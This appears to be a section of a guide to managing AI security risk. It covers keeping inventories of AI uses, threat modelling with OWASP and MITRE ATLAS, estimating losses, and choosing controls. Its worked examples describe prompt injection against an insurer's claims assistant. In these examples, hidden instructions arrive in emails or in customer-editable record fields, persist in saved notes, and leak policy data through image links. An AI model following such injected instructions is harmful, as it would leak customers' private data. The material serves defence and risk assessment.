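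Supplier questionnaires are the best way to find AI inside bought software. The company can ask which features use AI, whose model they run on, what data the model receives, whether the supplier trains on that data and whether a customer can switch the feature off. The answers go out of date when an update adds AI features, so a contract clause requiring the supplier to announce new ones is more reliable than another questionnaire. US federal guidance now tells agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. Questionnaires don't damage staff trust, but chasing two hundred suppliers takes months, so it makes sense to start with those that hold customers' data.

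Within a few weeks, the appliance company could ask its staff, read a year of card statements and write to its largest suppliers, while its engineers search the code. Much larger organisations will have to rely more on logs and scans.

### Estimating how much is still missing

If two search methods find some of the same AI systems, an organisation can also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many systems both missed. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

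In an invented example, an insurer's security team finds 60 AI uses in its sign-in and network logs, and the purchasing team finds 40 in its own records. Because 24 uses are on both lists, the insurer knows of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 uses.

To estimate the total, the insurer treats the purchase records as a test of the logs. Of the 40 uses in the purchase records, the logs had picked up 24, or 60%. If the logs pick up 60% of all AI uses, the 60 they did pick up are 60% of the total, and the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The usual formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

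60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

An estimated 24 uses would then be on neither list. Chapman's version of the formula, which statisticians prefer for small numbers, gives a total of 99 uses, with a 95% range of roughly 80 to 118.

The calculation assumes that a use on one list is no more likely than any other use to be on the second. In practice, the purchase records and the logs tend to include the same systems. When an insurer pays for a tool, it usually connects it to staff accounts, so paid tools show up in the logs more reliably than others. Comparing the logs with the purchase records therefore makes the logs seem more complete than they are. The overlap is too large, and dividing by it gives a total that is too low.

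Suppose the insurer's staff also use 50 free tools on their own phones, which neither method can detect. The two lists would still hold 60 and 40 uses, with 24 on both, so the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 150, with 74 uses missing from both lists. The logs would have recorded 60% of the paid uses but only 40% of all uses.

The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if the purchase records mostly turned up AI features inside bought software, which rarely appear in the logs, because the overlap would then be small. Missed matches also raise the estimate, for example when a tool appears under its product name in the logs and under its maker's name on an invoice. If the team missed four such pairs, the overlap would fall to 20 and the estimate would rise to 120.

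A third method that works differently is the best check. Suppose the insurer asks a sample of staff which AI tools they use, and they name 30, of which 15 are already among the 76 it knows about. That suggests its list covers only half of the AI in use, for a total of about 152. The insurer should believe this figure over the earlier 100, because staff could report the AI they use on their phones. It now knows of 91 uses and has good reason to keep looking.

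### What an entry should contain

The inventory needs to record enough about each AI use for someone to assess its risks without repeating the investigation. The appliance company might fill in an entry for its assistant as follows.

| Field | Support assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' emails about orders and returns |
| Owner | Head of customer support, by name; the support team leader as deputy |
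| Status | In use for a year; owner last confirmed the entry this month |
| Supplier and model | Hosted model: supplier, model name and version |
| Data it receives | Customers' emails, order records, returns policy, manuals |
| Where the data goes | Replies to customers, debugging logs, the model supplier |
| Permissions | Reads every order; sends mail in the company's name |
| Credentials | Name of its account on the order system; where engineers store its keys (never the keys themselves) |
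| Human checks | Sends routine replies alone; staff handle the rest |
| How the company found it | Already known to IT |
| Related documents | Supplier contract, bill of materials, risk assessment |

The permissions field probably matters most for security. Anyone who reads "reads every order" next to "sends mail in the company's name" can see the problem without knowing much about AI. The field recording how the company found each use takes seconds to fill in and makes the calculation above possible.

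A form with eleven boxes will put people off reporting a tool. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. GAO suggested requiring the key fields from the start. The officials were right about the first report, but a partial entry needs a deadline for completion. An organisation could accept the tool's name, its owner and the kind of data involved, then give the owner two weeks to fill in the rest.

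An organisation also has to decide what counts as one entry in its inventory. The IRS developed a model to help select tax returns to audit for research, and two other units then used it to select returns for actual audits. The IRS recorded all three uses in a single entry. GAO thought each use should have its own entry because the risks and benefits could differ, but IRS officials disagreed because the goal was similar. For security purposes, a new entry makes sense when the data, the permissions or the people affected change. If two departments use the same tool on the same data through the same account, a second entry only adds paperwork.

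An AI bill of materials describes a single system in more detail, listing its models, data and other components with the version and source of each. Manufacturers have long kept lists of parts, and software makers produce similar lists of the code libraries in their products. Two common formats for the software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

OWASP's table of engineering activities covers many of the components that belong on the list, including datasets, model files, system prompts, search indexes, tools and secrets such as keys. For the assistant, the list would include the supplier's language model, the current system prompt, the indexed policies and manuals, and the code that connects the assistant to the order system. It would also have the smaller model that the search index uses to match a customer's question with the right passage.

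The list is most useful when someone discovers a fault in a component. Suppose researchers report that an attacker has tampered with a widely used search model. A company with bills of materials can look up which of its systems contain that model instead of asking every engineer and relying on their memory. The list also helps testers follow OWASP's advice to record the model version and configuration with every test result.

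A bill of materials has gaps when the company didn't build the system. The appliance company can record the name and version of its supplier's model, but it probably can't list the training data. It should write "unknown" there, so that a later reader doesn't assume a blank means no problems were found. The bill of materials also leaves out how much the system can do, so the inventory entry still needs its permissions field.

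### How inventories go wrong

US federal agencies offer the most detailed public evidence on AI inventories, because a December 2020 executive order required them to publish inventories and GAO has checked the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other fifteen had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

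Reported use has since nearly doubled at 11 agencies with inventories, from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some agencies were slow to report any use. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first, with seven uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

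GAO's March 2026 review of the IRS is the most thorough look at a single agency. The IRS's internal list grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO checked the entries for missing fields and inconsistent dates, and found at least one fault in 62, about half. More than a quarter left out the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth left out the status or stage of development.

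The auditors looked for missing uses by reading documents and interviewing officials. They found that the Criminal Investigation unit had left out several contracted tools for gathering online information about suspects. Officials there planned to add seven more uses. The review gives no estimate of how many uses were missing from the list.

Part of the growth came from changes in what counted. Government guidance told agencies to include every regression model (a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others) in 2023 but not in 2024. Definitions may also explain some odd comparisons between agencies. The Defense Department reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 review of the department. The IRS, a far smaller organisation, had 225 by December 2025. A company that compares its total with a competitor's will have the same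 problem.

The most common mistake is to make an inventory once and not update it. At the IRS, 43 AI uses that began before the first public list in August 2022 did not reach the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The IRS also began work in November 2022 on AI to identify possible insider threats among users of its systems, but this was not in the inventory until June 2025. Anyone who planned the agency's security from the inventory in those two and a half years would have missed a system that monitors its own staff. A company can check for this problem by sorting its inventory by date. If nearly all the entries are from the same month and none has ever changed to "retired", somebody made the list for an audit and nobody has kept it up to date. How often to repeat the search depends on how the company tests its controls.

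An entry without a working owner is easy to overlook because the owner field may name a department or someone who has left. The IRS's research and analytics group said it lost 63 employees in 2025 who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and any entry that relied on one of them would have needed a new contact. The quickest test is to write to every listed owner and see who answers. An organisation can prevent the problem by giving each entry a deputy and checking the inventory whenever someone leaves.

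Owners also need to know that the inventory applies to them. Some IRS officials knew about the agency's AI rules but did not think they covered tools from contractors. Neither the agency's policy nor its requests for entries had explicitly mentioned contracts. "Tell us about your AI systems" is a weak request because owners may not realise which tools it covers. The head of operations will get better answers by asking about the translation site, the meeting transcripts and the new button in the email program.

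Inventories also commonly record a product without its permissions. An entry might read "office assistant, approved" and give a supplier and a renewal date, but not show which mailboxes the assistant can read or whether it can send anything. A reviewer can test for this by picking an entry and asking its owner what the system could read, send or delete today. If the owner has to ask an engineer, the inventory is missing the information that a risk assessment needs most. The reviewer should then compare the entry with the account's actual settings, because permissions tend to grow as staff ask for new features.

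An AI inventory can include all the required information and still lack useful detail. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), but the entries gave little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed.

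The number of AI uses at the IRS has grown faster than their documentation. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five of the agency's high-impact uses and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four of the five had no records of data quality testing. Staff said they had done the checks, but managers had not made recording them a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

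Staff are more likely to keep an inventory accurate if they get something from it. Two IRS units had each acquired AI to look for audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit told GAO they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other unit's work sooner. At the appliance company, a warehouse manager who can look up an approved translation tool in the inventory has less reason to paste contracts into a free chatbot.

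## Working out which threats apply and how large the risks are

Once a security team knows what data an AI system holds and what it can do, the team can work out which attacks apply to it and how much harm they could cause. The team starts with threat modelling. In OWASP's approach, the team asks whether each threat applies to the system in theory, how it could realistically happen and what its impact would be. The team then estimates the size of each risk.

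Suppose the insurer that counted its AI uses first assesses the assistant in its claims department. The assistant runs on a hosted language model. It reads customers' emails, can look up policies in the insurer's database, and can send messages without anyone approving them first. Staff decide whether to pay each claim.

### OWASP's decision tree

OWASP's decision tree is a series of questions about one system. Each answer adds threats to the team's list or removes them. The table gives the main questions in shortened form, with the insurer's answers.

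| Question | Threats that depend on the answer | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | If yes: direct prompt injection, where an attacker can write to the model and its output could do harm; indirect prompt injection, where the system feeds it untrusted text | Yes. Add indirect injection through emails |
| Who trains the model? | The organisation: poisoning of its data or model during development. A supplier: a model that arrives already poisoned | Supplier. Add the poisoned model, remove the rest |
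| Does the system add data to the model's input? | If yes: tampering with that data, and leaks from wherever the organisation stores it | Yes. Add both, for the system prompt and policy records |
| Who runs the model? | The organisation: tampering with the running model | Supplier. Remove, but check the supplier |
| Does the model classify things? | If yes: evasion | No. Remove |
| Does the organisation train the model on sensitive data? | If yes: training data extraction, and theft of the data from engineers' systems | No. Remove |
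| Did the organisation train a model that is worth stealing or open to evasion? | If yes: model theft | No. Remove |
| Is the input sensitive? | If yes: leaks of the input | Yes. Add, since claims can include medical details |
| Does the model produce text? | If yes: malicious code or links in the output | Yes. Add |
| None; this applies to every system | Overuse that runs up costs or stops the service | Add |

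Removing threats from the list is as useful as adding them. OWASP reports many cases of organisations protecting themselves against threats that effectively didn't matter to them. One example is an attack that reconstructs training data, which is no cause for concern if the data isn't sensitive. The insurer can ignore that attack because it doesn't train any models.

The team also has to ask whether the model can trigger actions, because the same attack does more harm if it can. OWASP's examples of actions range from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door on a ship. The team then has to check for a combination that OWASP, following the programmer Simon Willison, calls the lethal trifecta: an attacker can get text into the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send data out. The claims assistant meets all three conditions, so one email could make it look up other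 people's policies and send them to the attacker.

If one of the three is missing, the risk can be very small. OWASP describes an agent that is open to indirect injection but can't send anything to an attacker. If the organisation is only concerned about leaks, the threat stays theoretical and the organisation doesn't have to treat it.

The team needs to be careful before deciding that a system can't send data, because even an assistant that only displays answers to staff could leak it. An injected instruction could make the model include a link to a picture on the attacker's server, with a customer's details written into the link's address. When the reader's software loads the picture, it sends the details to that server.

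OWASP also recommends asking what an attacker would gain. A patient who photographs a skin complaint for a diagnosis has no reason to fool the model, so evasion is hardly a concern there. But a customer who photographs a dented car has an obvious reason to fool a model that estimates repair costs, so the insurer would put evasion back on its list of threats if it later added such a model.

For systems that retrieve documents, OWASP also asks what the system does when a security check fails. Suppose the claims assistant checks the sender's identity before opening a policy, but skips the check if the identity service responds too slowly. An attacker can then get past the check by overloading that service. Another question is whether deleting a document also deletes the copies in the search index, because otherwise the assistant can still quote from it.

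The tree is quick to use, and OWASP offers an AI tool that works through it by interviewing the system's owner. The result still depends on correct answers. An owner might say that the system adds nothing to the model's input because it has no document search, forgetting that the system prompt is also part of the input, so an engineer should answer alongside the owner.

### MITRE ATLAS as a second check

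OWASP organises its tree around the assets an attack could harm, whereas MITRE organises ATLAS around what attackers do. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gathering information, gaining access, maintaining it and stealing data. It also links techniques to mitigations, which are general defences against them. Using both may help the team notice threats it would overlook with only one.

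ATLAS also lists many techniques. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) assessed open-source projects against 54 of them, even after excluding those whose defences couldn't be checked in public code.

It is quicker to finish the decision tree first, then read through ATLAS and mark each technique as already on the list, irrelevant or missing. The team should write down why it considers a technique irrelevant, so that it knows which threats to reconsider if the reason no longer holds. For example, the insurer might rule out evasion "because staff decide every claim", but would need to reconsider it if it later let the assistant approve small claims.

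In this second reading for the claims assistant, the team might notice under information gathering that the model supplier's website names the insurer as a customer. An attacker could use that to pick the right model and rehearse emails on it. Under keeping a foothold, the team might ask whether an injected instruction could outlast the email that carried it. It could if the assistant saves a note of each exchange on the customer's policy record and reads the note next time.

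ATLAS doesn't show how common the attacks are, so the number of techniques that match a system is a poor measure of its risk.

### Mapping an agent's workflow

Agents need a closer look because they take several steps, and an attacker may be able to interfere at each one. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's guidelines for system owners, outlines how to identify risks from what an agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow to find where attackers could exploit weaknesses. Its worked examples cover different levels of autonomy and include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

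The insurer could map its claims assistant by listing each step, the text that enters there and who could have written that text.

| Step | Text that enters | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Message and attachments | Anyone |
| Look up the policy | Policy record, including free-text fields and earlier notes | Staff; the customer, through the website; the assistant itself |
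| Write and send a reply | None, but data leaves here | |
| Save a note on the policy record | The assistant's summary of the email | In effect, whoever wrote the email |

The first step is the obvious point of entry, but a team that thinks only about email would overlook the second. If customers can edit a field such as "preferred name" on the website, an attacker can put an instruction in it and wait for the assistant to open the record. An email filter wouldn't catch the instruction. In the last step, an injected instruction could return weeks later.

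A map like this works well for an assistant that can do only two or three things. OWASP warns that an agent with many tools has too many possible workflows for anyone to describe in advance. An agent that takes five steps with 20 tools could follow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences. The team can still map each tool separately, recording what text it brings in and what it can change or send. That takes 20 rows, though it can miss harm that arises only when the agent uses certain tools together.

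### Estimating a risk in money

The insurer now has a list of threats, with indirect prompt injection near the top, and needs to know how large each risk is. One method is to estimate how much it should expect to lose in a year. The best-known version, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), combines how often a loss happens with how much each loss costs. The FAIR Institute, a non-profit that promotes the method, has also applied it to AI.

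For the claims assistant, the calculation needs three figures. Suppose the insurer expects 12 injection attempts a year, thinks 5% would succeed, and puts the loss from each success at 200,000 euros:

12 × 0.05 × 200,000 = 120,000 euros a year

The 200,000 should include direct and indirect costs, both of which OWASP's guidance on impact covers. The insurer might estimate direct costs of 90,000 for investigators and lawyers and 60,000 for contacting customers about the leak and answering their calls. It might then add 50,000 for indirect costs, namely penalties and lost business.

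The 5% is the figure the insurer knows least about when it starts, so it should try others:

| Success rate | Expected successes a year | Expected loss a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 24,000 euros | 11% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 120,000 euros | 46% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 480,000 euros | 93% |

The expected loss is an average over many years. At a 5% success rate, the insurer would lose nothing in just over half of all years, 200,000 euros in about a third and at least 400,000 in the rest. A company that could survive a loss of 120,000 euros but not 400,000 needs to know these probabilities as well as the average.

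The percentages in the last column assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts may not be, because an attacker who finds wording that works will probably use it again before the insurer notices. Successes would then cluster, so more years would pass without a loss and a few would be much worse.

The range from 24,000 to 480,000 euros is wide, but it shows that the success rate is the figure to investigate. The insurer can measure it by sending the assistant its own injection emails. If 10 out of 200 succeeded, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%. That would narrow the expected loss to between 65,000 and 215,000 euros, provided that real attackers were about as skilled as the testers.

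### Why attack frequency is hard to estimate

The number of attempts is harder to estimate because there is little data on how often people attack AI systems. A successful injection may leave no obvious trace. The claims assistant would send an ordinary-looking message from its usual account, and the logs would look normal. The customer whose data leaked might never find out, or might not connect the leak with the insurer.

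Organisations that notice an attack have little reason to publicise it. Even when they have to report a leak of personal data, the report may not mention that the attack came through an AI system. Counts of published incidents also leave out how many systems are in use. Ten known attacks on claims assistants would be a much higher rate if there were fifty such assistants than if there were fifty thousand.

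People also count attempts differently. If one attacker sends 300 versions of the same email in an afternoon, that could be one attempt or 300, and the success rate has to use the same definition of an attempt. Figures go out of date quickly because suppliers replace their models, and attackers have more reason to try as companies give assistants more access.

An organisation can collect some of its own data. Suppose the insurer searches a month of incoming email for hidden instructions and finds one case. That suggests 12 attempts a year, but a single case is very weak evidence. Standard statistics for rare events give a 95% range from fewer than one attempt a year to about 67. At a 5% success rate and 200,000 euros per success, the expected annual loss could be from 3,000 to 670,000 euros. If the insurer searched a whole year's email and found 12 cases, the range would narrow to between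 6 and 21 attempts, with an expected loss of about 62,000 to 210,000 euros. The search would still miss any hidden instructions it didn't recognise.

Without attack counts, the team has to judge likelihood from the circumstances. OWASP lists factors from several methods, including its own, FAIR and ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for managing information security risks. The factors include how easily an attacker can reach the system, the skill and money an attack takes, the motive, the number of potential attackers and the risk of getting caught. Anyone can email the insurer, writing an injection takes minutes, and claims involve money. The team therefore has good reason to expect attacks, but it can't tell from these facts whether to expect five a year or fifty.

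### Grids of likelihood and impact

Many organisations avoid these figures by rating likelihood and impact in a few broad bands and placing each risk on a grid, or heat map. Squares with high likelihood and high impact are red, and those with low values for both are green.

Suppose the insurer uses three bands each for likelihood and impact. Medium likelihood means between once in ten years and once a year, and medium impact means between 50,000 and 500,000 euros. At a 5% success rate, the claims assistant would have 0.6 successful injections a year, each causing a loss of 200,000 euros, so its injection risk is medium for both. At a 1% success rate, the risk would be in the same square, although the expected loss would be a fifth as large.

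Each square covers a wide range of risks. A risk in the middle square could cost, on average, as little as 5,000 euros a year (a loss of 50,000 once in ten years) or as much as 500,000 (a loss of 500,000 once a year), so risks that differ a hundredfold would have the same colour.

A grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one risk happens nine times in ten years and costs 450,000 euros each time, or 405,000 a year on average. Another happens eleven times in ten years and costs 55,000 each time, or about 60,000 a year. The first is rated medium for both likelihood and impact, while the second is rated high for likelihood and medium for impact. The insurer would therefore treat the second risk first, even though the first costs nearly seven times as much per year.

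The result also depends on how the team divides up its risks. Suppose injection through emails, through attachments and through policy records would each succeed 0.09 times a year. If the team lists them as one risk, the combined likelihood is medium, at 0.27 times a year, but listing them separately makes all three low.

Some teams number the bands from 1 to 3 and multiply them, which makes the result look more precise. But a likelihood of 2 isn't twice a likelihood of 1. In this insurer's bands, it could mean ten times as many losses. Bands with only names are worse, because two assessors can use "likely" to mean quite different things. Huang and colleagues similarly complain that the scoring matrices in existing AI assessments often depend on the assessor's interpretation.

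Defenders of risk grids usually reply that they are quick and that everyone understands them. OWASP presents them as a way to communicate risks so that managers can concentrate on the most severe ones. The insurer has 91 known uses of AI, and at ten minutes each it could place them all on a grid in about two working days. Estimating the risk of each in money would take months, and most of the estimates would rest on guesses. A board member may also mistake an estimate of 120,000 euros for a measured fact, which is less likely with a yellow square on a grid.

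In many cases, grids are also at least as precise as the evidence behind them. If the insurer knows only that its loss lies between 24,000 and 480,000 euros, rating the risk "medium" discards little information. The defects matter more when the insurer has to decide how much to spend, or which of two medium risks to treat first. A sensible compromise is to define the bands in numbers, use the grid to sort all 91 uses, and estimate losses in euros only for the few that are near the top or would be expensive to fix.

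### Ratings from fixed rules

Huang and colleagues propose a method that scores controls instead of estimating how often attacks happen. An assessor looks for evidence of each control in specified places, such as configuration files and published security policies, and scores the control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). For example, a limit on how often someone can use the system scores 1 if it is the same for everyone, 2 if the organisation sets it for each customer and 3 if it adapts to what is happening.

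Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating for each ATLAS technique. Each mitigation depends on mandatory controls and on alternative controls that can replace one another. Its strength is the score of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest alternative, whichever is lower. If the mandatory controls score 3 and 2 and the alternatives score 0 and 1, the mitigation's strength is 1.

A technique's feasibility, or how achievable the attack is against those controls, is also rated from 0 to 3. Some mitigations are "core" because they block something the attack needs. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the technique gets the worst rating, 3, however strong the other mitigations are. It gets the best rating, 0, only if every core mitigation has full strength and every supporting one scores at least 2. The system's owner rates the impact separately.

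Huang and colleagues tested this on five open-source projects, from vLLM, which runs large language models, to a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. They could score only 15 of their 62 controls, because evidence for the rest lies outside public code. They also gave every technique the same impact, so the tests show only how controls change the ratings.

Raising up to eight controls to the top score in each project lowered the projects' total ratings by between 7% and 18%, but every project still had attack techniques with the worst feasibility rating. KServe, which runs models on servers, had 19 both before and after the change because it still lacked the core defences against them. An organisation can therefore spend its budget on general improvements without reducing its worst problem.

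Huang and colleagues then made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic bill of materials and a tool that scans the code for weaknesses. In each project, one of the 54 techniques dropped by one level.

The method has fixed rules, but its scores still depend partly on the assessor. When a second assessor scored two of the projects from the same evidence, the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores (60%) and were within one level on 29. On KServe, they agreed exactly on only 7 of 15. Most disagreements arose where a document described a practice but no file proved that the project enforced it.

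The ratings also depend heavily on who writes the rules. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory in one variation, all five projects got the worst feasibility rating for all 54 techniques, both before and after the improvements. The ratings would then not distinguish a careful project from a careless one.

They also used software to search every possible combination of scores for contradictions, such as a stronger control leading to a worse rating, and found none. This shows that the rules are consistent, but the ratings could still be wrong, and the tests didn't compare them with real attacks.

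The method would be most useful to the insurer for tracking progress. An auditor could trace the claims assistant's rating back to particular files and see whether it had improved since last year. The insurer could not judge from the rating whether a control that costs 30,000 euros a year is worth buying, but it could at least start to do so from the money estimate.

### Errors that spoil an assessment

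A common error is to rate the model and ignore the system around it. OWASP warns that conclusions about a model's security don't automatically apply to the application, documents, tools and servers connected to it. Suppose the insurer uses the same model for the claims assistant and for a chatbot that answers questions from public leaflets, and injection succeeds 5% of the time in both. Each success could cost 200,000 euros in the claims assistant, while in the chatbot it might produce an embarrassing answer, so a single rating for the model would be wrong for at least one of them.

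Another error is to score a risk before checking the system's permissions. The insurer's team might assume that the assistant can open only the policy of the customer who wrote in, since that is all it needs. A leak of one policy might cost 5,000 euros, so the expected loss would be 12 × 0.05 × 5,000, or 3,000 euros a year. If the assistant's account can open every policy, the expected loss is 120,000 euros a year, 40 times the team's estimate, and the team would have given the risk too little attention.

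If the team must produce a score before anyone has checked the account's settings, it should assume the widest access the account could have. Huang and colleagues similarly score a control as missing if they can't find evidence of it. This can overstate a risk, but it gives the owner a reason to supply the evidence.

Organisations also mistake a supplier's certificate for a risk assessment. If the model supplier has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, that is some evidence that it manages its own security properly, which is relevant to threats such as tampering with the running model or leaks of customers' emails from its servers. But the auditor who issued the certificate has never seen the insurer's database permissions or the "preferred name" field on the insurer's website, where the claims assistant's largest risk lies.

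Even for threats the supplier is responsible for, the insurer should check what the certificate covers. It may cover the supplier's offices and billing system but not the service that runs the model. OWASP recommends checking the evidence a supplier provides for its controls. If the supplier won't explain how it deals with a threat, OWASP says the organisation can accept the risk, add its own protections or not use the supplier.

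## Choosing controls and deciding who runs them

The insurer has now listed the threats to its claims assistant and roughly estimated the expected loss from the worst one, emails with hidden instructions, at 120,000 euros a year. It has to decide which controls to pay for and which to leave to its model supplier. Several bodies publish controls for AI systems, so the insurer doesn't have to invent its own, but some lists give more guidance than others on which controls to choose.

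### From a threat to its controls in SAFE-AI

Kressel and colleagues designed SAFE-AI to fit into the prepare, select and assess steps of NIST's seven-step security cycle. In the prepare step, staff look up the threats to an AI system and the weaknesses that make each one possible. In the select step, they choose controls from SP 800-53 to counter those threats and add them to the system security plan, which records the system's controls. In the assess step, assessors interview the system's owner and other staff about each control.

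Kressel and colleagues split a system into four elements: the environment (servers, networks and storage), the platform (the operating system, the application and the AI software), the model, and the data that trains or tunes the model. Every risk needs a control in at least one element.

The split is useful because the same control can require different work in each place. Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, covers who can log in to the servers, what the assistant's plugins can open and who can edit the training data. A team that ticked off "least privilege" once for the whole system might have checked only the servers.

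The data element has a gap because Kressel and colleagues limit it to training and tuning data. The insurer has no such data, and its policy records and system prompt matter much more, so the insurer should add them to this element.

Suppose the insurer later trains a model to estimate repair costs from photographs of dented cars. An attacker could delete the model or alter it so that its estimates are too high. Kressel and colleagues call this threat "loss of models" and link it to the ATLAS technique of eroding a model's integrity. They mainly advise controlling access, above all who can write to the model's files. They list ten controls, several of which apply to more than one element.

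| Element | Controls from SP 800-53 | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Access enforcement, least privilege, least functionality, out-of-band channels | Let only one release account write to the model's folder; switch off services the server doesn't need |
| Platform | Access enforcement, separation of duties, least privilege, event logging, access restrictions for change | Have one engineer approve each version that another engineer built |
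| Model | The five platform controls, plus content of audit records, least functionality, failing in a known state, tainting (hidden marks that reveal a stolen copy) | Log who changed the model and when; send photographs to human assessors if it won't load |
| Data | Least privilege | Restrict who can edit the training photographs |

Even with these controls, an engineer with legitimate access could sabotage the model, and someone could corrupt it without anyone noticing. For sabotage by an engineer, Kressel and colleagues refer readers to their entry on insider threats, where they add system monitoring and an insider threat programme but warn that controls can't remove the risk completely.

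The insurer could reduce both risks by looking beyond this entry. None of the ten controls is a backup, so an organisation that used only these might have nothing to restore after a deletion. Kressel and colleagues cover backups under another threat. The ten controls also omit integrity checking, which could catch the corruption. The insurer would store a fingerprint of the approved model file (a short code calculated from its contents) and compare it each time the model loads. Organisations using SAFE-AI should read the related entries before accepting a residual risk.

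Indirect prompt injection is the most important threat to the claims assistant. Kressel and colleagues list six controls for it, all on the platform, including least privilege, system monitoring and input validation. They note that attackers can plant instructions in any data source that nobody controls, which limits how well these controls can work. Under "excessive agency", they recommend limiting an AI component's functions, permissions and autonomy to what it needs. They also recommend that a person approve every action and that the systems it connects to check authorisation themselves.

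Some entries seem to come from particular projects. One refers to Google's software for reading documents and another to a "gatekeeper" at the IRS who checks incoming forms. Other organisations can use these as examples, but will have to work out the equivalents for their own systems.

Kressel and colleagues mark 100 controls in SP 800-53 as potentially affected by AI. NIST also publishes three baselines, starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. Of the 100 controls, 78 are already in the moderate baseline, 7 are only in the high one and 15 are in none.

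An organisation that runs the moderate baseline therefore has 22 controls to consider adding. These include penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system), monitoring accounts for unusual use, and recording where components came from. It also has 78 to look at again. For example, the insurer probably already logs every query to its policy database, but the log won't show which email prompted the assistant to make each one.

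The interview questions help assessors who know ordinary IT but not AI. For least privilege on the platform, one question is what stops the language model from having too much autonomy, which few people would think to ask about an ordinary IT system. But the expected answers are sentences with blanks for the owner to fill in, so an owner can fill in every blank and still describe poor security. An assessor still has to judge the answer and compare it with the account's settings.

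Assessors should also edit the questions before using them. For example, one question under the control for failed logins is about how many sessions a user can have open at once.

### Other lists of controls

NIST's overlays should eventually do more of this selection for organisations. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, and can also add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

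NIST plans control overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In early December 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (the title changed in October), offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026.

In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The claims assistant would need the volumes on generative AI and agents, and NIST placed agents last. The insurer can't wait for them, but it can copy NIST's method. NIST starts with known attacks on AI, finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them, identifies which of those an organisation should already have, and adapts the controls to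 each use.

The outline contains eleven sample controls and names about fifty more as candidates. NIST proposes new explanatory guidance for all eleven samples, but it changes a value in only one and doesn't change the wording of any requirement. Under least privilege, for example, it explains that an organisation should set minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people. If the rest of the series is similar, it will help organisations apply familiar controls to AI but add few entirely new ones.

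The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, divides its AI Controls Matrix into 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff devices. For each control, the Alliance gives separate guidance to different parties, such as model providers, application providers and their customers. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives the guidance for customers.

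The independent assessments control requires the provider to bring in qualified outside assessors at least once a year. The customer has to read the report, look for gaps that affect its own use and raise any concerns. This division of duties is the matrix's main advantage for a company that buys its AI. The guidance is less helpful where the parties' duties overlap. For the audit policy control, the customer gets a short statement of scope and then the same six instructions as the providers, almost word for word. It would have to work out which make sense for a company that only uses the service.

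The OWASP AI Exchange has more than 50 controls in four groups. These cover managing security (through policies, supplier checks and ordinary IT security), making models more resilient, monitoring their inputs and outputs, and limiting the data they hold and what they can do. OWASP links each threat to its controls, so a team that has finished the decision tree can go straight to the relevant ones. It leaves the details of ordinary controls, such as how to manage accounts, to other guides.

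OWASP also warns that many controls are expensive and can make a model work less well. Many need their settings adjusted too. If the insurer sets its email filter to block anything suspicious, the filter may hold back a genuine customer's email containing "please ignore my last message and cancel the claim".

For a company like the insurer, OWASP's list is probably the best place to start, with SP 800-53 for detail on particular controls and the AI Controls Matrix for drawing up supplier contracts. A US federal agency already organises its security around SP 800-53, so SAFE-AI would save it more work.

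### Controls that customer and supplier share

Large organisations run some controls, called common controls, once for all their systems. The service that checks staff logins is an example. In a hybrid control, someone else provides part of the control and the organisation does the rest. Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on an AI service to be hybrid, whether the provider is an outside company or another department. When the organisation allocates and documents its controls, they want it to determine exactly which parts each side handles.

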